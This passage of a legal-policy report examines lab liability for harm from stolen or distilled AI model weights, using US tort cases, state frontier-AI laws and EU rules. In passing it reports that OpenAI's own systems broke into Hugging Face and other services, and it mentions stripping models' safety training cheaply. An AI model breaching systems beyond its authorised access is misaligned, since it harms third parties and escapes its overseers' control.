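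Courts sometimes relax this requirement. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), a woman died of a lung disease after a naval hospital prescribed too high a dose of a drug. The judge reasoned that if an act is wrongful because it makes a certain kind of accident more likely, and that accident happens, a jury may infer that the act caused it. This reasoning would help the families if criminals took the weights, but much less if a state did, because the missing measure had hardly changed the state's chances of taking them.

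Causation would be hardest to prove for distilled outputs, as the Korean breaches suggest. Most of the evidence about what the copier trained on, and how much the outputs helped, would be in the files of a foreign company that would not want to share it.

If the copier had distilled several labs' models, the families might ask the court to divide the damages among the labs. California's Supreme Court allowed something similar in 1980 for women injured by DES, a drug their mothers had taken during pregnancy. The women couldn't tell which company had made the pills, so the court let them collect from the manufacturers according to market share. But those companies had all sold the same drug. A distilled model combines what it learned from several labs' models with its developer's own work, and nobody has a reliable way to measure how much of its hacking ability came from each lab.

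### Superseding cause

A superseding cause is a later act that ends the legal responsibility of whoever acted earlier. The lab would argue that the theft and the attack were superseding causes because they were serious crimes committed by other people. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, write that the modern trend is to accept this defence only if the defendant couldn't have foreseen the misuse.

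The victims need only show that the lab could have predicted the general kind of harm, not this particular gang or its exact method. They could also rely on section 449 of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of American tort law. Under that section, a crime doesn't excuse a defendant whose conduct was negligent because it made that crime likely. The main reason to secure weights is that someone may steal them, so the theft would be a weak defence for a lab that failed to secure them.

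Older cases about dangerous or valuable property suggest how judges might treat AI models. Courts decided several of these cases as questions of duty, but foreseeability mattered in all of them.

| What the criminal took or used | Case | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A car with the key left in it | *Richards v. Stanley*, California, 1954 | The owner had no duty to protect others from a thief's bad driving |
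| An unlocked bulldozer | *Richardson v. Ham*, California, 1955 | The owners had a duty to secure it |
| Illegally obtained handguns | *Hamilton v. Beretta*, New York, 2001 | The makers owed the shooting victims no duty |
| A gun taken from a house | *Jupin v. Kask*, Massachusetts, 2006 | The homeowner had a duty to store it securely |
| Employees' personal data | *Dittman v. UPMC*, Pennsylvania, 2018 | The employer had a duty to protect it from hackers |

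The two Californian decisions came a year apart, and the court distinguished the bulldozer from the car because few people can control a bulldozer and it can do enormous damage. The stolen weights of a powerful hacking model are closer to the bulldozer. The Massachusetts case also helps the families, because the homeowner had let a man with a history of violence come and go freely, much as a lab might give access to its weights to an employee who seemed suspicious.

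The data breach case is useful mainly for the court's holding that the hackers' crime didn't excuse the employer, since the employer had created the conditions for a breach. But the employer had required its workers to provide the data, whereas the hospital patients had no dealings with the lab.

Distillation more closely resembles the handgun case. The makers had sold their guns lawfully, and the guns passed through distributors, dealers and buyers before reaching the people who fired them. The court thought the connection between the makers and the shootings was too remote. In the invented case, the copier trains a new model and publishes it, and the gang then chooses to use it. Choi thinks developers have a stronger argument that misuse was unforeseeable when third parties have retrained the model and it behaves quite differently from the original.

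Gun makers have additional protection that AI developers lack. The Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act of 2005 bars most suits against gun makers and dealers over crimes committed with their products. The law has exceptions, including one for companies that knowingly break laws on selling or marketing guns. Families of children killed at Sandy Hook Elementary School used that exception to sue the gun maker Remington, whose insurers settled for $73 million in 2022. In June 2025 the Supreme Court unanimously threw out Mexico's suit against American gun makers because Mexico hadn't plausibly alleged that they had aided and abetted illegal sales.

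Congress could give AI developers similar immunity. Until it does, foreseeability will matter a lot, and a lab may itself have supplied much of the evidence that the harm was foreseeable. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that many AI companies acknowledge the possibility of serious misuse, which makes it harder for them to argue in court that they couldn't have foreseen it. Anthropic, for example, has written that distilled copies of its models could help people carry out cyberattacks. A lab's security policy may also describe the kind of thief who later took the weights.

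This gives labs a reason to study their models' dangers less and publish less about them. Ramakrishnan considers that especially disturbing because society relies heavily on the labs to discover those dangers. A lab can use its warnings to show that it took the problem seriously, but the warnings will count against it if it then did little. Van der Merwe and colleagues suggest that legislatures could require companies to investigate and document risks, and specify that doing so counts as evidence of care.

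### Who would pay

The families of the patients who died have suffered the kind of harm that courts most readily compensate. The hospitals' position is less certain, because courts often reject negligence claims for purely financial losses such as lost profits. In 2019, California's Supreme Court rejected claims by businesses near Los Angeles for income they had lost because of a gas leak. Choi notes that data breach cases have become an exception. The hospitals would have a better claim if the attack had damaged their equipment.

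The people most to blame are unlikely to pay damages. The gang may be anonymous, and if a foreign state stole the weights, the Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act would probably protect it. The Act has an exception for wrongs that cause injury or damage in the United States, but in 2017 a federal appeals court refused to apply it to Ethiopia's alleged electronic spying on a man in Maryland, because part of the wrong had taken place abroad. A private company that distilled the model has no immunity under the Act, but an American judgment against it may be impossible to enforce.

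Under joint liability, the lab could have to pay nearly all the damages. The traditional rule lets a victim collect the full amount from any party responsible for the injury, and that party must then try to recover the others' shares. Many states have limited or abolished the rule. California keeps it for economic losses, such as medical costs and lost earnings, but each party pays only its own share of damages for pain and grief.

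Suppose the jury finds the lab 10% responsible and the gang 90%. Of the $2 billion, $1.5 billion is economic loss and $500 million is compensation for pain and grief.

| Rule | What the lab pays |
|---|---|
| Each party pays only its share | $200 million |
| Full joint liability | $2 billion |
| California's mixed rule | $1.5 billion + 10% of $500 million = $1.55 billion |

The lab could owe less in damages if other parties were also at fault. If the hospitals had ignored a known weakness in their network, the jury could assign them part of the responsibility and reduce their award. Anat Lior, a law professor quoted in Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026), thinks that leading labs are often best placed to bear primary responsibility, but that companies hosting or deploying a model may deserve a share too.

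If the lab paid only its own share, the families would bear most of the loss themselves, even though they did nothing wrong. LawAI, a research institute, argues that victims will go without compensation if they can sue only hostile actors with little money. Still, making a lab pay nearly eight times its share may seem unfair.

The damage from a large enough disaster would exceed even the lab's assets. Ramakrishnan gives an example of a lab worth $5 billion whose model could cause $200 billion in damage. The lab can choose between three sets of safety measures. The last two columns, calculated from his figures, add the cost of the measures to the expected loss.

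| Measures | Cost | Chance of disaster | Total cost to a lab that always has to pay | Total cost to society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $100 million | $4 billion |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $60 million | $2.01 billion |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $75 million | $1.05 billion |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $205 million | $400 million |

Society would be best off with the comprehensive measures. But the lab can't lose more than its $5 billion, so if it must pay for every disaster regardless of fault, the basic measures are cheapest for it. A negligence rule can lead the lab to take more care, because a lab that takes enough care pays nothing for the disaster. If courts accept the advanced measures as enough, the lab will choose them, since $50 million is less than $60 million.

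Ramakrishnan writes that negligence also gives the lab a significant incentive to adopt the comprehensive measures. But on his figures, if courts demand those measures, a lab that cares only about money will still prefer to spend $10 million and risk bankruptcy.

The nuclear industry offers one way to deal with this. According to Kierans and colleagues, American law caps the industry's liability for an accident at the maximum insurance available to it. Operators that fail to secure their plants remain liable for harm that third parties cause as a result. Compulsory insurance would make some money available quickly, and insurers might charge careless labs more. But Van der Merwe and colleagues warn that insurers may find catastrophic AI risks too uncertain to cover.

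### Suits over crimes by users

The closest real cases concern people who used a hosted chatbot before committing a crime. Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *OpenAI Is Now Facing Over 50 Consumer Harm and Wrongful Death Lawsuits* that OpenAI faced more than 50 suits over deaths and other harm to consumers by September 2026. Thirty new suits concerned a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, where Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people and then herself on February 10.

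OpenAI had banned Van Rootselaar's ChatGPT account in June 2025 after she repeatedly described gun violence. Employees discussed whether to tell the police, but the company decided against it, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised by the Chinese news site ifeng. Victims and their families accuse OpenAI of negligence and of aiding and abetting the shooter.

In a motion that became public on December 7, OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the suits. It argued that it doesn't have the "special duty to warn" that a psychotherapist has when a patient seriously threatens an identifiable person (Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026) quotes the filing). Courts have recognised that duty since a California case in 1976. OpenAI also said that ChatGPT had refused the shooter's prompts more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times.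 Days earlier, Judge Jacqueline Corley had ruled that most of the conversations could become public, but she did not rule on liability.

OpenAI made a similar argument about a 2025 shooting at Florida State University. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that the company said it couldn't have known what the gunman planned. That defence is harder to make about Tumbler Ridge, because OpenAI employees had seen enough to consider calling the police.

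The most important early ruling came in a case about a suicide rather than a crime against someone else. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed a mother's suit against Character.AI, a chatbot company, to proceed after her son's death. The judge also accepted that a chatbot could be a product, which would allow claims under the rules for defective products. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court will review the decision.

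None of these suits would settle the invented case. The Tumbler Ridge families say that OpenAI should have warned the police about a particular user, while the hospital patients' families say that the lab should have secured its own property. OpenAI could win on the duty to warn without helping a lab that stored its weights carelessly. The rules on defective products wouldn't help the patients' families. Ramakrishnan points out that they cover products a company sells or distributes, and the lab never sold or distributed the stolen weights.

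### Should the rules be stricter or looser?

Some lawyers would hold labs liable without proof of carelessness. The law already does this for a few abnormally dangerous activities. Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, compares developing leading AI models to blasting with dynamite or keeping a pet tiger, where the person responsible pays for the harm however careful they were. Under this rule, the hospital patients' families wouldn't have to show which precaution the lab should have taken. The lab might even have to pay if a state committed the theft and the lab had no reasonable way to stop it.

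Porcaro (2026) made a similar case in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, after OpenAI's own systems had broken into Hugging Face and other services. Strict liability is easier to justify for incidents like that than for theft, because the comparison with an escaped tiger is close when a lab's own model does the damage, whereas a stolen model follows the thief's instructions. LawAI proposes a narrower rule that would impose strict liability for attacks on critical infrastructure and for harm from biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons. The attack on the hospitals would probably qualify.

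Ramakrishnan opposes strict liability for misuse because a lab receives only part of the benefit its model creates but would have to pay for all the harm. He imagines a model that teaches programming so well that one of its pupils becomes a successful hacker. If the lab had to pay for the hacker's crimes, it might stop the model from teaching many honest people. Weil answers that governments can subsidise useful kinds of AI. Ramakrishnan replies that a general subsidy would still leave the lab with a reason to withhold any particular answer that someone might misuse.

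That objection is strong for distilled outputs, which the lab also sells to honest customers, but weaker for stolen weights, since careless storage benefits only the lab. Strict liability for theft could still discourage labs from building useful models, and it wouldn't solve the problem of harms larger than a lab's assets.

Opponents of developer liability would instead narrow it. Andrew Ng, an AI researcher and entrepreneur, has argued that only particular applications of AI should create liability, not the general models they are built on. Dean Ball, who now works at OpenAI, writes in his newsletter Hyperdimensional that he would prefer AI companies and their customers to divide the risks by contract, with a shield against tort claims for companies that take part. He worries that broad liability could halt software innovation.

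A reader of the newsletter objected that contracts do little for people who never signed one. Ball's proposal allows contracts to provide for bystanders, but the hospital patients would have had no say in the terms, and a gang with stolen weights has no contract. Ball accepts that his system probably couldn't cover catastrophes by itself. His alternative, shielding labs from suits if they follow agreed safety practices, would fit the invented case better. It would give the lab a clear security standard, though the families might receive nothing if the lab had met it.

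Van der Merwe and colleagues would use liability to supplement regulation. If they had to choose one, they would probably choose regulation, because suits can take years and can't make a company fear losses greater than its assets. But they think liability can substitute for good rules until they exist, and afterwards encourage companies to do more than the rules require. In his later article, Ramakrishnan calls regulation "urgently required" and says liability alone is inadequate and in some ways perverse, because it discourages labs from looking for dangers.

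Neither regulation nor negligence law would compensate the families if the lab had taken reasonable care and a state had stolen the weights anyway. ARI's *AI Liability Report The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (2025) discusses no-fault schemes, which pay victims quickly without deciding who was to blame. Such a fund, paid for by the labs or taxpayers, would suit that case better than a lawsuit, but someone would have to set it up before the attack.

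## What legislation requires of developers in the United States and the European Union

Legislatures can set developers' duties before any harm occurs, whereas in a negligence suit a court decides afterward what the lab should have done. Three American states have passed laws requiring the largest AI developers to publish safety plans that cover how they protect their model weights, but the laws set no minimum level of security and give victims no new right to sue. The EU requires adequate security and can impose much larger fines. From December 9, 2026, its product liability rules will cover software.

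### California's SB 1047

In August 2024, California's legislature passed a much stricter bill, SB 1047, written by the Democratic state senator Scott Wiener, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29. The bill would have applied mainly to models whose training took more than $10^{26}$ computing operations and cost more than $100 million.

Developers would have had to secure a model before training it. The protection would have had to suit the model's risks, including "advanced persistent threats", meaning skilled and well-funded hackers who often work for states. Developers would also have had to be able to shut down every copy they controlled and to hire outside auditors. If someone stole the weights and the theft demonstrably increased the risk of a disaster, the developer would have had 72 hours to report it.

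The bill also covered what other people did with a model. It required a developer to take reasonable care that neither its model nor modified copies of it would cause or materially enable a "critical harm", such as a weapon that caused mass casualties or a cyberattack on critical infrastructure that did at least $500 million in damage. A copy counted as a new model only if someone retrained it with at least $3 \times 10^{25}$ operations at a cost of more than $10 million. Removing a model's refusals costs a few thousand dollars, so the original developer would have had to plan for copies altered that way.

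If a violation of these rules had caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the state could have sought a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and up to 30% for later violations. For a model trained with $500 million of computing power, the maximum penalties would have been $50 million and $150 million.

Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, argued that developers can't predict every use of their models and that the bill would punish them for other people's misuse. She and Meta warned that it would discourage companies from publishing weights. That concern was fair, since nobody can recall published weights. But the bill required only reasonable care, and a company that can spend $100 million on training can afford to test altered copies of its model.

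Supporters, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, considered the bill a bare minimum. Negligence law may already require developers to take similar care, so the bill's main addition was to let the state enforce that duty, sometimes before anyone was hurt.

Newsom objected that the bill covered only the largest models, although smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* says instead that he "buckled under industry pressure". His stated reason looks weaker because exactly a year later he signed a law with the same computing threshold.

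### The three state laws

That law was SB 53, also written by Wiener. Transformer called the bill "watered-down" and reported that Dean Ball, a prominent critic of SB 1047, had given SB 53 a roughly 75% chance of passing. The law applies most fully to "large frontier developers", companies that have trained a model with more than $10^{26}$ operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

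California's SB 53, as reproduced in AGORA's database of AI legislation (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), requires little of developers on security. A large developer must publish and follow a safety plan that describes its practices to "secure unreleased model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer" by insiders or outsiders. "Unreleased" presumably includes the weights of a hosted model, since customers can use the model but never receive the weights.

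A company could therefore promise only the second-lowest of RAND's five security levels and still comply. It can also weaken its plan later if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. This rule would have allowed Anthropic's decision in May 2025 to exclude more insider attacks from its security standard. Because the law penalises a company for breaking its plan, the company's lawyers have a reason to limit what the plan promises.

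California's rule on reporting theft is weaker than the one in SB 1047. A developer must tell the state about unauthorised access to its weights, or their removal, only if this "results in death or bodily injury", and it has 15 days from discovering the incident to do so. A 24-hour deadline applies to incidents that pose an imminent risk of death, but a theft doesn't count as an incident until someone is hurt.

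In the hypothetical hospital attack, the lab would have to report the theft once it learned that patients had died. If the gang had caused the $2 billion loss without hurting anyone, the lab probably wouldn't have to report the theft. The law also covers disasters that cost more than $1 billion, but a cyberattack counts only if the model carried it out with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". An attack probably wouldn't count if the gang chose the targets and approved the main steps, as the hackers who used Claude Code did in 2025.

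New York at first went much further. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (RAISE Act, 2025) required large developers to put appropriate safeguards in place and barred them from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Developers had to report the theft of model weights within 72 hours if the theft was evidence of increased risk, even if nobody had been hurt. Penalties could reach $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

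The act also set three conditions for holding a developer responsible for harm that another person inflicted. The developer's activities had to be a substantial factor in the harm, the other person's conduct had to be a foreseeable and probable consequence of those activities, and the developer had to have been able to prevent or reduce the harm by reasonable means, such as better security. These conditions are close to what a victim would have to show in a negligence case.

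New York replaced this version before it took effect. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, from the law firm Wiley, the governor signed it in December 2025 after agreeing on changes with lawmakers, then signed the amendment on March 27, 2026. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) contains California's wording on weights, but requires developers to describe their practices "in detail". Developers must again report a theft only if it leads to death or injury, but the deadline is 72 hours. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027. It creates an office that may consider further reporting requirements, so New York might extend the duty to thefts that haven't yet hurt anyone.

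Illinois followed with SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on July 7, 2026. It has the same wording on weights, the same condition for reporting a theft and the same 72-hour deadline as New York's law. Its main addition is an annual independent audit from 2028, which Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state-level effort to regulate frontier AI* describes as a first. The auditor checks whether a company follows the law and its own plan. An auditor could discover that a company keeps weights on laptops after promising not to, but a company with a weak plan could still pass.

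In California the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. In New York and Illinois it is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. In the negligence example, good protections cost $40 million a year, so a company that cared only about fines wouldn't buy them unless it expected dozens of violations. In practice, the laws put pressure on companies more through publicity and the evidence they create for lawsuits than through fines.

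None of the three laws makes developers liable for what others do with a model. Illinois and New York specified that their laws create no private right to sue, and in California only the attorney general can seek the penalties. New York's law also lets a developer argue that someone else was responsible. But all three leave existing law in place, so victims can still sue for negligence and might use a developer's failure to follow its safety plan as evidence.

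The computing threshold also leaves out some models that matter here. A common estimate of training computation is six operations for each active weight and each token. DeepSeek's V3 uses 37 billion of its weights at a time and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens:

$$6 \times (37 \times 10^{9}) \times (14.8 \times 10^{12}) \approx 3.3 \times 10^{24}$$

That is about a thirtieth of the threshold. California's legislature acknowledged in SB 53 that smaller models may pose catastrophic risks in the future and that more legislation may then be needed.

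### Bills that would shield developers

Some bills would reduce developers' liability in exchange for transparency. Illinois's SB 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, would apply to developers that publish a safety protocol and a transparency report and follow the protocol before releasing the model. They would be liable for a critical harm only if they caused it intentionally or recklessly, so a victim could no longer win by proving ordinary carelessness.

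The bill would have protected developers from liability only in the worst cases, which it called critical harm. It defined critical harm as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in property damage, caused by either a weapon of mass destruction or a crime that an AI committed without meaningful human involvement. A lab that carelessly lost its weights could still be sued over the hospital attack, because people directed it. But the lab might be immune if terrorists used the same weights to make a biological weapon that killed 100 people.

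Munis (2026), in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground*, reports that OpenAI backed the bill and Anthropic opposed it. OpenAI said the bill would reduce the risk of serious harm while letting people and businesses have the technology. Anthropic called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". Gabriel Weil, who favours stricter liability for labs, objected that developers would get near-total protection in return for a very weak requirement. Anat Lior pointed out that proving a company had acted intentionally would be very hard. Their criticism seems right, especially since the bill waived the publication requirements for a model the developer didn't expect to differ materially from one it had already evaluated.

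Within weeks, in testimony on May 12, 2026, OpenAI withdrew its support for the liability shield and endorsed mandatory audits, according to X-Risk Daily's *OpenAI reverses course, backs mandatory third-party AI safety audits in Illinois* (2026). SB 3444 doesn't seem to have become law.

In Congress, Senator Cynthia Lummis proposed a narrower liability shield in 2025. Her RISE Act would protect developers when a professional such as a doctor uses their model and a client is harmed, provided they have published technical documentation about the model. The bill has little bearing on stolen or copied models.

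### Whether Washington can override the states

Congress could replace the state laws with a federal one (pre-emption), but it hasn't. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to drop a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. In December President Trump used an executive order to direct the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

The privacy group EPIC has contested every federal move of this kind since then, and argues that neither a president nor an agency can override state AI laws (Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026)). EPIC is right that a president can't do this alone, but an agency sometimes can, though only with authority from Congress.

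In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft that would pre-empt state AI laws for three years and write existing federal programmes into law (Kelley, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*, 2026). A safety group said the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Obernolte had less to offer once Illinois had passed its audit requirement, and Hashim argues in *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring* that any federal deal would now have to include audits. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (2026), Smith expects the state laws to survive the Democrats' midterm victory but thinks the victory could lead to a federal standard.

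All three states let a developer report incidents under an equivalent federal rule instead of the state's own, though Illinois would accept only a federal rule that also required audits. OpenAI calls the spread of nearly identical state laws "reverse federalism", according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. In August 2026, after its own security incidents, OpenAI asked California to add rules to SB 53 (Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). Large labs can afford to comply, and a single national standard suits them better than separate rules in each state.

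### Broken promises and the Federal Trade Commission

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, can act against a lab without an AI-specific law because federal law forbids "unfair or deceptive" business practices. A claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to their choices, and the FTC doesn't have to prove that anyone lost money.

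In 2020, the FTC accused the video-call company Zoom of advertising end-to-end encryption while keeping keys that could unlock customers' meetings. Zoom settled and agreed to run a security programme. A lab that told customers that only 20 employees could copy its model's weights, when 500 could, might face a similar complaint. It would probably argue that customers choose a chatbot for its answers and don't care who can copy the weights. That argument would be weaker if the lab had advertised its security.

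A lab can avoid this kind of deception by promising less. When Anthropic narrowed its security standard and later dropped its commitment to pause, it published the changes, so the new policies would be hard to call deceptive. The FTC could still object if the company had broken a promise while that promise was in force.

The FTC can also treat poor security as unfair, even if the company made no promises about it. The agency must show that the practice causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid, and that the benefits don't outweigh the injury. In a case against the hotel company Wyndham, a federal appeals court confirmed in 2015 that weak protection of customers' data can be unfair under this test. Applying the test to the theft of model weights would be new, because the people hurt by a stolen model may never have been the lab's customers. A first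 violation usually leads to an order to improve, and a company that breaks the order can be fined more than $50,000 per violation.

The FTC began investigating Anthropic and OpenAI in summer 2026. It asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (October 2026). Axios reported later that month that the agency had also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and from people at other AI companies. The document requests could cover security promises, but nobody has publicly said that the FTC is examining how the labs protect their weights or prevent distillation.

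### The EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act directly requires developers to protect their most powerful models. Under Article 55(1)(d), the provider of a general-purpose model with "systemic risk" must ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. The Act's introductory text mentions model theft and accidental leaks, and suggests securing the weights. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) explains that the Act presumes systemic risk when training took more than $10^{25}$ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The Act applies to companies that offer models in the EU, wherever they are based.

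The Code of Practice, a voluntary guide published in July 2025, defines "adequate" more precisely. Companies that sign it must decide which attackers their security should stop, including insiders and outsiders who don't work for states. They must also keep a register of every device and place where weights are stored, encrypt the weights, and have external reviewers check their security. A draft had set RAND's SL3 as the minimum, but the final version lets each company set its own security goal based on its models' capabilities.

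Signatories of the Code don't have to apply these protections to a model less capable than one anyone can download. A release like Zhipu's GLM-5.3 could therefore reduce what the Code requires of labs with weaker models.

The Code has much stricter rules on reporting theft than the American state laws do. A signatory must tell the EU's AI Office about a serious security breach, including the removal of weights, within five days of learning of it, even if nobody has been hurt. Regulators could then warn likely targets before an attack, while regulators in California might not hear of the theft until after one.

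OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the Code in 2025, and Meta refused. A company that doesn't sign must still comply with Article 55 and show the authorities how it does so.

Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) found in *Regulating AI Agents* that the EU AI Act contains relatively little on malicious use of AI agents, whereas the Code of Practice requires extensive measures to prevent misuse. Article 55 of the Act requires providers to assess and reduce systemic risks, which under the Code include cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction. Developers must therefore work to prevent serious crimes by their users, but the Act doesn't require them to compensate victims.

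People who modify a model can avoid the Act's obligations more easily. Under the European Commission's guidelines, someone who alters another company's model takes on a provider's duties only if the change is significant. The usual test is whether the change used one-third of the original training computation, which is about $3.3 \times 10^{24}$ operations for a model at the systemic-risk threshold. Gomes points out that the most dangerous changes need almost no computation, and cites researchers who undid a model's safety training with ten examples for less than $0.20. The rule is reasonable for a small firm that adapts a model to its own business, but it does not cover people who remove a model's refusals and share the result.

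Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, test models, restrict them, and order a provider to reduce a risk or withdraw a model from the market. It can also fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with $50 billion in annual revenue could face a fine of up to $1.5 billion, which is 1,500 times California's maximum for one violation.

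### The EU's new product liability rules

Compensation in the EU depends on other laws, including the revised Product Liability Directive. The directive holds manufacturers liable for harm from defective products even if they weren't careless, and it explicitly treats software, including AI, as a product. It applies to products put on the market after December 9, 2026, and each of the EU's 27 countries must write it into national law.

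A product is defective if it is less safe than the public is entitled to expect or than the law requires. Courts must consider cybersecurity requirements that affect safety, so a product can be defective because it is too easy to hack. If a defect and the act of a third party, such as a hacker, together cause the damage, the manufacturer's liability to the victim "is not reduced or disallowed", though the manufacturer can try to recover the money from the hacker afterwards.

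The directive is much better for some victims than American law. In the negligence example, a jury found the lab 10% responsible, and California's rules limited what it owed for pain and grief. Under the directive, a manufacturer whose defective product contributed to the deaths would owe the families full compensation for the losses the directive covers. Judges can also order companies to disclose evidence. If the technical facts are excessively difficult to prove and the claim is likely to be right, judges can presume that the product was defective or that the defect caused the harm.

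However, the directive may not help people hurt by stolen weights. A manufacturer isn't liable for a product it didn't put on the market, and the lab would say it sold access to a hosted service and never supplied the stolen copy. Victims would have to argue that weak security at the lab's data centre made the service itself defective. That argument seems weak, because the rule on hacking mainly covers products whose own weaknesses let an attacker hurt people, such as a hacked heating system. The rule that a third party's act doesn't reduce liability helps victims only after they have proved a defect.

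The directive excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. A hobbyist who shares an open-weight model would normally be exempt, but a company that publishes weights to attract customers to its paid service might not be. Someone who substantially modifies a product and puts it on the market counts as its manufacturer, which could cover a business that sells a model with its refusals removed. Gomes relies on the directive to hold those who deploy modified models responsible, but it would have little effect on someone who uploads one anonymously.

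The directive also covers only some kinds of harm. People can claim for death, injury, damaged private property and destroyed or corrupted personal data, but companies can't claim. The families in the hospital case could sue, but the hospitals would need another legal basis to recover their losses. Bank customers whose records a hacker had only copied, as in South Korea, would probably get nothing under the directive.

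The EU had planned to address such gaps with a companion law, the AI Liability Directive, proposed in 2022. It would have helped people who sue for negligence by letting courts order disclosure of evidence and sometimes presume that a company's breach of duty had led to the AI's harmful output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. A negligence claim against a lab in Europe therefore still depends on each country's law.

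### Copying through outputs

None of these laws expressly requires a developer to stop others from training on its model's answers. The rules on theft in the state laws and the Code concern weights, which a distiller using 25,000 false accounts does not obtain. If a developer chose to include distillation in its safety plan, the states could penalise it for not following the plan.

New York's original RAISE Act came closest to regulating distillation. It covered models made by "knowledge distillation" from a frontier model if the computing cost more than $5 million. The act didn't forbid distillation, and its safety duties applied only to companies that had spent over $100 million on computing for frontier models, so a small company that copied a model would have been exempt. The act also required developers to report "unauthorized use" of a model if it was evidence of increased risk, which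 might have covered a large distillation campaign. New York later removed both provisions.

The AI Act has a slight, indirect effect on model copying. Under its introductory text, the computation used to generate synthetic training data counts towards a model's total, and that data could include answers from someone else's model. Producing a token takes about two operations per active weight. If the copied model had 100 billion active weights, the 1.5 trillion tokens that Alibaba allegedly collected would add about $3 \times 10^{23}$ operations, or 3% of the systemic-risk threshold. An addition of that size would rarely change which rules apply. The US federal bill against model extraction would punish foreign copiers but wouldn't require labs to protect themselves.

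| Law | Must the developer protect its weights? | Must it report a theft? | Maximum penalty | Does it answer for what others do? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Yes, including against sophisticated attackers | Within 72 hours, if the theft demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm | 10% of the model's computing cost, then 30% | It had to take reasonable care to prevent critical harm, including from most modified copies |
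| SB 53, California | It must publish a plan and follow it | Within 15 days, but only after death or injury | $1 million per violation | No new liability |
| RAISE Act, New York (from 2027) | As in California, but in more detail | Within 72 hours, but only after death or injury | $1 million, then $3 million | No new liability |
| SB 315, Illinois (plans and audits from 2028) | As in California, with annual audits | Within 72 hours, but only after death or injury | $1 million, then $3 million | No new liability |
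| FTC rules | It must not mislead customers, and very weak security may be unfair | No | Usually an order first, then over $50,000 per violation of the order | No |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Yes, adequately; the Code lists measures | Within five days under the Code, even if nobody is hurt | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | It must reduce the risk of serious misuse, but owes victims nothing under the Act |
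| EU Product Liability Directive | Only if weak security makes a product defective | No | No fines; full compensation for the harms covered | Yes, if its defective product contributed |
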